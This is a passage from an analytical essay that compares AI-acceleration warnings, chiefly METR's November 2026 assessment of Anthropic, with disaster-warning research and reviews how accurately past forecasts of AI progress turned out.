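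The experiment compared false alarm rates between 53% and 68%, so it can't rule out a stronger effect over a wider range. Its participants were also students playing for small prizes. But other evidence also suggests that people can tolerate false alarms. LeClerc cites hurricane research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would evacuate again.

Forecasters can avoid false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before issuing a warning, but they will then miss more disasters. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that US tornado forecasters have made this choice, and that Simmons sees merit in it. Another option is to explain false alarms openly. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends this to protect trust, but also warns that people become less likely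 to act over time when a hazard produces many false alarms.

### A warning about AI research in November 2026

On November 5, 2026, METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, estimating that AI progress was about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI itself. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Four days later, Mowshowitz called the situation grim and said time was running out.

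The table compares this warning with a good flood warning, using the five topics that Mileti and Peek say every warning should cover.

| Topic | Flood warning | AI warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source | The local weather service | METR, with data from Anthropic |
| Hazard | The river will rise three meters | AI research is speeding up, with disputed consequences |
| Location | Streets below the bridge | Potentially everywhere |
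| Time | By 9 p.m. | Possibly less than a year until AI research is fully self-improving, by Mowshowitz's "naive extrapolation" |
| Instructions | Walk to the school on the hill | No agreed action |

METR published its report openly, so anyone who follows AI could easily hear about it, but understanding it was harder. Readers could take an acceleration factor of 2 to mean a small change, twice as much danger, or proof that progress will keep getting faster, but none of these follows from the number alone. Radiation alerts are a better comparison than flood alerts, because most people know too little about radiation or AI to fill in what a short message leaves out.

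**Believing and confirming.** People with no access to Anthropic's systems had to decide whether to trust METR, which had examined internal data and interviewed staff with Anthropic's permission. Anthropic also removed some material from the public version. METR said this included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Anthropic may have had good commercial or security reasons, but readers could not check some of the most important evidence.

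Readers looking for confirmation could find several sources that agreed. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Opus 5.5 model had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. The writer Benjamin Todd extended a trend in Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. But all three warnings rely on Anthropic's own data, so they are not independent.

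Better confirmation would come from tests that don't depend on Anthropic, or from outside investigators with similar access to another developer. Public evidence was weaker in November. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at publicly available models could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. A careful reader could therefore fail to confirm the warning even if it was correct.

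**Observing the threat.** A person who hears a flood warning can go and look at the river. The closest equivalent for AI is trying the latest public models, but companies keep some of their strongest models internal. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says companies can also run AI systems with far more computing power than the public can. Trying a public model can show that AI is improving, but not how much AI is speeding up research inside a company.

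Social cues are also hard to interpret. Observers may conclude that insiders aren't worried if developers keep training more powerful models, but a worried company might also continue because it expects its competitors to. Changes of mind are more informative. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only a 1.15x to 1.3x speedup for the year. A warning from people who had expected a smaller effect is harder to dismiss as a fixed opinion, though they could still be wrong.

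**Personalizing.** In a flood, the people in danger are usually the ones who need to act. With AI, most people can do little beyond pressing politicians to act, which is less immediate than evacuating. A person can therefore believe the warning and feel personally at risk but have no obvious next step.

Those who could act may also disagree about whose job it is. Lindell and Perry cite early earthquake research in which people prepared less because they thought the federal government was mainly responsible. AI creates a similar problem for institutions, since a developer may wait for the government to set rules while the government waits for developers to provide better evidence.

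Mowshowitz mentions that governments could prevent the worst outcome by stopping the companies, or the companies could choose to stop. The journalist Kelsey Piper made a more limited proposal, that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which might reveal the redacted findings. In Lindell and Perry's model, a subpoena would be a search for information and a halt would be a protective action. Developers could also take smaller steps, such as monitoring their AI systems more closely or delaying a release.

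How well a protective action works often depends on what other people do, and for AI this is a serious obstacle. A family that leaves a flood zone is safer even if its neighbors stay, but a company that stops AI research gets much less protection if its competitors continue, and it bears the full cost of stopping. Its managers might therefore believe the warning and still refuse to act alone, which would not be evidence of normalcy bias.

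The lack of a deadline makes delay even more likely. Someone can accept that fully self-improving research could be less than a year away and still have no date by which they must act. They can wait for the next model, report or expert comment, much as people put off preparing for an earthquake.

### Where the comparison with disasters fails

Disaster warnings usually come from an agency that the public knows and that has a recognized duty to issue them. AI has no equivalent that developers, governments and the public all accept. METR can investigate only what companies allow it to see, and it can't order anyone to act, so the November warning is expert advice that no one is obliged to follow.

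Some of the people who warn about AI are also building it. Mowshowitz says METR's findings were consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves. Staff at these companies have the best information, but their motives are hard to judge. A company has a reason to exaggerate how much its AI speeds up research, because the claim advertises its product, and a reason to understate it, because the claim could lead to regulation. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive is stronger.

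There are also too few past cases to estimate how often warnings of self-accelerating AI research are false. LeClerc's students saw 60 nights and learned the outcome of each. An AI developer may get no clear feedback for years, and even then people may disagree about what counts as a false alarm. METR's claim that progress has doubled in speed can be true even if no disaster follows. If a warning correctly gives a 10% chance of disaster, no disaster will follow nine times out of ten. And if precautions prevent a disaster, the warning may look unnecessary.

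Finally, nobody has rehearsed a response that everyone involved accepts. Robyn Wilson, who studies decisions about risk at Ohio State University, told the South Carolina broadcaster SCETV that people should write a plan before severe weather arrives and, when a warning comes, go to their safe place before looking for more information. This works because sheltering for an hour takes little effort and is easy to reverse. Halting AI research for a year would be expensive and difficult, so developers have a better reason to check first. They could still follow part of Wilson's advice by agreeing in advance on smaller precautions, such as briefly delaying a release, that would start immediately while outside investigators checked the warning.

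## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

The accuracy of past forecasts of AI progress partly determines how seriously to take a warning about AI. If exponential growth bias were the main source of error in these forecasts, most would have been too low. Many were too low, but outdated information, a wrong growth rate or an expected slowdown can also produce a low forecast.

### Experiments on expectations about AI

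*Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018) reports six online studies of how people in the United States judge growth and AI. In one, 455 people guessed, without a calculator, what a $1 bank deposit growing at one of six rates would be worth after 20 and 40 years.

| Growth per year | Correct value after 20 years | Guesses too low | Correct value after 40 years | Guesses too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
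| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | 80% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |

At 50% growth, the median guess for year 40 was about $135. Someone who ignored compounding would have said $21, so most people allowed for some compounding, but far too little. In Levy and Tasoff's formula, the median guess corresponds to an α of about 0.25.

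Another study asked 213 people in September 2017 when computers had become, or would become, able to do various tasks. The median answer for beating a professional poker player was 2020, although an AI had already done it earlier in 2017. The median for identifying types of cancer was 2030, while Meikle dates that achievement to 2016. Up to 15% of participants answered "never" for tasks that computers had already completed.

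Meikle explains these answers by exponential growth bias, but they are weak evidence for it. Someone who hadn't heard about the poker match couldn't have learned of it by understanding compounding better. Different people answered the bank questions and the AI questions, so the studies also can't show whether people who misjudge growth are more likely to underestimate AI.

If the bias lowers people's expectations of AI, laypeople should expect human-level AI later than experts do. Meikle predicted this but found no support for it. In the table, high-level machine intelligence means AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The Turing test requires a computer to pass as human in an hour of typed conversation.

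| Median date for | Laypeople | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2040 | 2045 |
| 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2055 | 2075 |
| 50% chance of passing the Turing test | 2030 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of passing the Turing test | 2050 | 2075 |

The comparison is imperfect because the experts answered several years before the public did. The 21 experts asked about the Turing test, for example, answered at a conference in 2009, before AI beat leading players of Go and poker. Still, the comparison gives no sign that ordinary people are unusually slow to expect powerful AI.

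The remaining studies tested whether people resist unwelcome conclusions. In one, 802 participants chose answers about how computer intelligence compares with human intelligence today and how fast computers are improving. They then saw what their answers implied for 50 years later. For example, someone who answered that humans were 1,000 times as intelligent as computers, and that computers improved by 50% a year, saw that computers would become about 600,000 times as intelligent as humans. Half of the participants compared computers with chimpanzees instead of humans.

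Agreement with the result, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. The gap was statistically significant but small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of at least 50% a year, the gap was wider, at 4.31 against 4.89.

Meikle attributes the gap to motivated reasoning, since people presumably mind being overtaken more than chimpanzees being overtaken. But people may simply find it more plausible that computers will far surpass chimpanzees. All the averages were also slightly above the middle of the scale, so participants as a group did not reject the idea that computers would surpass humans.

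In another study, 639 people rated their agreement with predictions about AI, such as that computers would be able to do most human tasks by 2060. Agreement averaged 4.16 for predictions presented alone, 4.15 for those paired with a benefit such as more freedom, and 3.66 for those paired with a harm such as mass unemployment. The lower agreement with harmful predictions looks like resistance to bad news, although someone could accept the technical prediction and doubt only the unemployment.

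The final study, with 909 people, tested whether the two biases make each other worse. Participants read that computers would help with, or take over, a number of jobs that grew by a fixed amount, by 10% or by 50% a year. They were less willing to accept bad outcomes (3.48) than good ones (4.09), and less willing to accept the outcome of 50% growth than of fixed growth. But Meikle did not find that faster growth made people significantly more resistant to bad outcomes. The biases may still add up, since each can lower an estimate on its own. (For 50% growth, the prediction was that computers would reach essentially all jobs by 2055. The figures participants had read imply 2038, so the prediction was more cautious than it should have been.)

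According to the University of Kansas, *Unaware and Unaccepting* (Meikle and Bonner, 2024) included two experiments with several hundred Americans, who resisted the implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. They may have been unable to compound the rate or unwilling to believe the result. They may also have reasonably concluded, on seeing the result, that the rate they chose was too high.

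### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Real forecasts can eventually be checked against events, which makes them a better test than opinions about the distant future. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers.

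Four of those outcomes concerned AI. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, academic knowledge and reading comprehension. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
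| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A single miss would prove little, because outcomes with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The four outcomes are also related, since progress in language models helped with all of them. But the chance of all four happening cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%.

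These misses are hard to attribute to linearization. A test score can't keep growing exponentially because it is capped at 100%. Scores often follow a logistic curve, so a forecaster who extends the slow early stretch will be too low, and one who extends the steep middle will soon be too high. The Olympiad question concerned a single event, so forecasters had no curve to extend unless they chose some other measure of mathematical ability.

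The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Result in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tons a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The forecasts for carbon capture were 32 and 60 times too high. A general habit of extrapolating growth linearly would not usually produce such overestimates. The forecasters may have expected policies and company plans to succeed but AI researchers to struggle. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which helped them on the AI questions and hurt them on the climate questions. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

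Individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or one that continued the current trend. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so these results don't prove that extending the trend is the best way to forecast AI.

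People's accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term catastrophic risks, so the superforecasters' surprise at AI's test scores doesn't show whose estimate of those risks is right.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The forecasters in the next test expected much more from AI. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked readers to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI found that half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. If even this group underestimated progress, general skepticism about AI would be an unlikely explanation.

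The median forecasts for five tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. The starting scores include those of o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024.

| Test | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
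| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The largest forecasting error was on Cybench. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and saw two likely causes. Some respondents expected the test to be hard without looking at its trend, and others thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Neither cause is a failure to account for compounding growth. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents were too optimistic, partly because they expected scores to keep climbing steeply until they neared the maximum.

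A few people ignored a ceiling altogether. The maximum possible score on RE-Bench is about 1.82, and some forecasts were higher than that.

Revenue has no such ceiling in the short run, so it is a better test for exponential growth bias. Survey respondents forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, meaning what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

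A straight-line forecast would have been lower still. Revenue cannot be negative, so its rise over the past year cannot exceed its present value, and repeating that rise can at most double it. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, so a straight line based on the past year could not have reached $10 billion. Epoch AI found that many respondents had instead applied a growth multiple, expecting revenue to double or triple in a year.

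The forecasts were too low for two other reasons. The OpenAI part of the survey's starting figure was from August 2024, and by December the combined total was already about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same multiple of the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for $6 billion of the $14 billion miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

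Some respondents may also have forecast too low because they misread the question, though Epoch AI doubts that this explains much. If annualized revenue grew steadily from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the companies' total revenue during the year was only about $15 billion, close to the median forecast, so people who thought the question was about that total could have been nearly right. But of the 33 explanations respondents gave, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full-year total.

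OpenAI raised its rating from medium to high for the danger that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or similar weapons. Respondents had given this only a 30% chance. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much other people think about it.

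### Forecasts of time horizons in 2026

On January 14, 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon of any AI model would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster (*Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

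Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra raised the year-end forecast to more than 100 hours. METR's estimate was very uncertain, and Cotra didn't take it literally. But the model had completed, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's tests that would take a person more than eight hours. AI agents had also done some precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a web browser.

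Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new tests by November 20. If growth continues at their 3.6-month doubling time, the figure will be about 35 hours at the end of December. The original forecast now looks good, and the revised one looks much too high.

Neither forecast extrapolated linearly, since doubling the five-hour horizon would have given only ten hours. The revision looks more like an overreaction to a striking new model. A rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice as long as METR reported. The 12-hour estimate was probably too high, or else the old and new tests are not comparable.

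Three differences make it hard to score these forecasts precisely.

- METR changed its tests. Cotra's revised forecast concerned tasks like those in the old set, while the new set contains longer and harder ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of its human completion times are estimates.
- The results cover only public models, and not all of those. METR warns that it may skip some releases. Developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, and these could have longer horizons.
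- The measurements may be wrong by a large factor. If the November figure is off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. That range would still exclude 100, but the match between 24 and 27 is partly luck.

Nguyen and Fithian found that, outside the easy range between 2 and 30 minutes, task difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling of the time a human needs. An error of a given ratio therefore represents roughly the same difference in difficulty for any forecast of several hours.

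The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports another set of forecasts, from a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between April 20 and May 11, experts, superforecasters and members of the public predicted what the longest horizon on METR's stricter 80% measure would be at the end of 2026, and in which year it would reach eight hours. It was 1.5 hours when the survey began.

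The table compares their median answers with three simple projections from the same starting point.

| Forecast or projection | End of 2026 | Reaches 8 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 6.4 hours | February 2027 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 3.4 hours | September 2027 |
| Straight line through the experts' 2026 forecast | 3.4 hours | September 2028 |

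On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the rise that forecasters had expected by December had already happened.

The experts' and superforecasters' predictions for the end of 2026 roughly matched what METR's original seven-month doubling time implied. They probably erred by using an old growth rate rather than by failing to compound, because METR's estimate of the doubling time had fallen to about four months by then. Updating the rate would have largely fixed the error.

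The longer-range answers are better evidence that respondents treated exponential growth as linear. The superforecasters' date of 2028 matches a straight line through their 2026 forecast, and the experts and the public expected even slower growth. If the experts were right, the horizon would more than double in the last eight months of 2026 and then take at least three years to rise from 3.4 hours to eight.

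Respondents could also have given these dates because they expected a slowdown. Some may have thought that developers would run short of computing power or that METR would struggle to build long enough tests. Expecting the trend to slow can be sensible, but these dates imply that it would slow very sharply, and soon. Each figure is also the median answer to a separate question, so it may not describe what any single person believed.

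METR's November figure of 27 hours doesn't show whether the LEAP forecasts were accurate, because it is a 50% horizon and the 80% horizon is much shorter. Faisal cites calculations by the author and investor Ramez Naam, extrapolated from METR's chart, that imply 80% horizons of roughly 5 to 11 hours. If those estimates are right, the end-of-year forecasts were too low, and an 80% horizon of eight hours may come years earlier than the experts expected.

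### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than humans within about two and a half years. Its writers projected exponential growth, and in places assumed that growth would accelerate. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they concluded that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a quantity predicted to grow tenfold would have grown about 4.5-fold.

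The largest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the forecast, reaching about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The AI Futures Project concluded that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario had assumed.

The grade for time horizons depends on which version of the forecast one uses. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the scenario's forecasting model. It was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the steeper path in the graph that accompanied the scenario, but that graph contained an error.

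The correct path also steepened later, to a predicted 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. Public models had a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November, and their 80% horizon must have been shorter. A super-exponential forecast can therefore look accurate in its first year and be far too high in its second.

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonably strong arguments for expecting a time horizon of eight hours by then, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress had sped up, but without the large jump those arguments suggested.

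Self-driving cars are an older example. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, who wrote the leading AI textbook, when such cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell answered 2025 or 2030, which he considered more pessimistic than most experts' forecasts. The median answer from 100 laypeople was 2055. People were still doing almost all of the driving at the end of 2025, so the laypeople's caution was at least partly justified. Even if the technology improves exponentially, it takes time to replace a country's cars and change its laws.

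Models can also do better on tests than at work. According to Faisal, Naam used data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate 80% horizons on the companies' own real-world tasks. The estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. A forecaster could predict METR's test results exactly and still greatly overestimate what the same models can do in an ordinary job.

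## Judging whether AI research is accelerating itself

A few companies hold most of the evidence about whether AI is speeding up AI research. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each disclosed some of it, and the results seemed to conflict.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, staff numbers, AI use and the computing power used to train models. They did not try Anthropic's unreleased models, and Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they did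 not ask to.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. An unreleased model has no launch date, so METR could date it by the day most employees got access. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
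| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes partly from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A scale that stretches the distance between the strongest models makes recent progress look faster, as in Lewis's objection to time horizons.

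METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also exaggerate the later speedup.

The figure for public models is also smaller. Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is about 1.2 times the pace estimated for 2025 and 1.7 times the pace for 2024. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tests between the estimates.

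METR based its judgment on more than the index, and not everyone on the team agreed. The judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, whose results a computer can usually grade. Messier work may have sped up less.

### What caused the speedup

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in AI progress. METR thought factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. By October 2026, its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but it called this estimate substantially uncertain.

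If the factor is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the factor without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then be progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. With the same 80% share, the speedup would be about 1.2 times if the overall factor is 1.3, and 2.1 times if it is 3.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. A new training method seems to explain that speedup better than automated research does.

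The case that AI is responsible this time therefore depends heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR could not publish some of Anthropic's key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of its bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also says that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

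Secrecy can lead people to disagree even when they all reason well. Someone who trusts METR's judgment should be more confident that AI caused the speedup than someone who relies only on the published data.

METR has its own incentives. It took no payment from Anthropic but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. These are reasons for caution, but METR still reached a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's public report had.

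*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though staff described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI ability kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

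In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International covered the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

These statements may describe different periods, since the lab could have sped up after it collected the October data. They can also both be true of the same period. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, so that progress would have slowed to 80% of its old pace without AI. If AI makes research 25% more productive, progress returns to its old pace (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and a chart would show no acceleration despite AI's large contribution.

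Incentives could also explain the difference, since a lab may use a technical report to reassure people who worry about automated research and an interview to impress customers. Without knowing which figures Kavukcuoglu had in mind, we can't tell whether the lab changed its assessment or only what it emphasized.

Google's results do not refute METR's either. One company may speed up before another, and the two used different indexes. Google's and Anthropic's shares of automated work are not comparable, because Google counted code changes and Anthropic counted research and development tasks. A task that Claude leads under human supervision might still fall within Google's 88%.

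### OpenAI's data and the gap between tests and work

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported on November 18 that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tests. Naam used this kind of data to estimate that 80% time horizons on real work are 33 to 41 times shorter than METR's chart implies.

Such a gap is not by itself evidence against accelerating progress. If real-work horizons are always 41 times shorter than test horizons, both have the same doubling time. At METR's November pace, real-work horizons would reach any given length about 19 months after test horizons did.

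Test horizons and real-work horizons grow at different rates only if the gap between them, measured as a ratio, is changing. If test horizons grew tenfold in a year while the gap doubled, real-work horizons would have grown fivefold. Checking whether the gap is changing would take measurements of similar real tasks at two or more dates.

A fairly small cause can also produce a large gap. Suppose a model's 80% horizon on clean tests is a fifth of its 50% horizon, and 15% of real tasks fail whatever their length, perhaps because the request was unclear or the model lacked a password. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the model must succeed on 94% of the remaining tasks. On METR's curve, that cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of its clean-test value. Such failures could account for part of the gap, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

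These results matter because judgment could remain the bottleneck in self-accelerating research. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Developers

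Employees of AI companies see new models before the public does, and some see training results as they come in, which protects them from relying on outdated information. But they may confuse how fast they work with how fast the company's models improve, or get so used to steady automation that they stop noticing it. Their careers also depend on the company, and they often own shares in it.

METR's randomized trial from early 2025 is the best evidence that programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterward they believed it had done so by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

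Exponential growth bias cannot explain this mistake, because nothing was compounding. Normalcy bias would have led the programmers to underestimate the change AI was making, but they overestimated it.

The trial tested tools that are now obsolete. In a follow-up published in February, METR (2026) found that returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR thought programmers were probably faster with AI than a year earlier, but called its data very weak evidence of how much faster. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and its timings were unreliable for people running several AI agents at once.

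Surveys are an easier way to measure productivity, but they depend on the same kind of self-assessment that misled the programmers in the trial. In its May report on a survey about AI use, METR (2026) says the most severe problem is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey for its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

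Anthropic later reported that its Mythos model had made employees four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what question the staff had answered and how long they had spent on it. These details matter because employees could give very different answers to "How much faster do you write code?" and "How much more research do you finish?"

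By October 2026, several large numbers about Anthropic were in circulation.

| Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| About 2 times | How fast its models improve on well-specified tasks, compared with an earlier period |
| 8 times | How much code its engineers ship, compared with 2021 to 2025 |
| 12 times | How much faster staff think the best internal model makes their own work |
| 26% | The share of research and development that Claude leads, with people supervising |

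The eightfold figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. If AI makes code easier to write, engineers may write more code of little value.

The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated them as very loose evidence. If staff overestimated their speed by as much as the programmers in the 2025 trial did, the true figure would still be about eightfold, but there is no particular reason to expect an error of the same size.

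A large gain in individual speed is compatible with a twofold acceleration. Cotra shows this by working backward from the overall pace. A model's ability depends on training compute and on algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add up:

overall growth = growth of training compute + growth of efficiency

If overall growth doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, the entire increase must come from faster growth in efficiency. Efficiency's growth rate must triple if the two had been growing equally fast, or rise 2.5-fold if compute had been growing half as fast as efficiency.

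Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of the amount of work. Multiplying the rate by 2.5 then requires 2.5², or about 6.3, times as much work, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

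The result depends heavily on that assumption. A 2.5-fold improvement would need 3.7 times as much work if labor had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and 21 times as much if the weight were 0.3. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain but finds its agreement with the staff polls surprisingly close. That agreement is weak support for the estimate, because the polls and the assumption could both be wrong.

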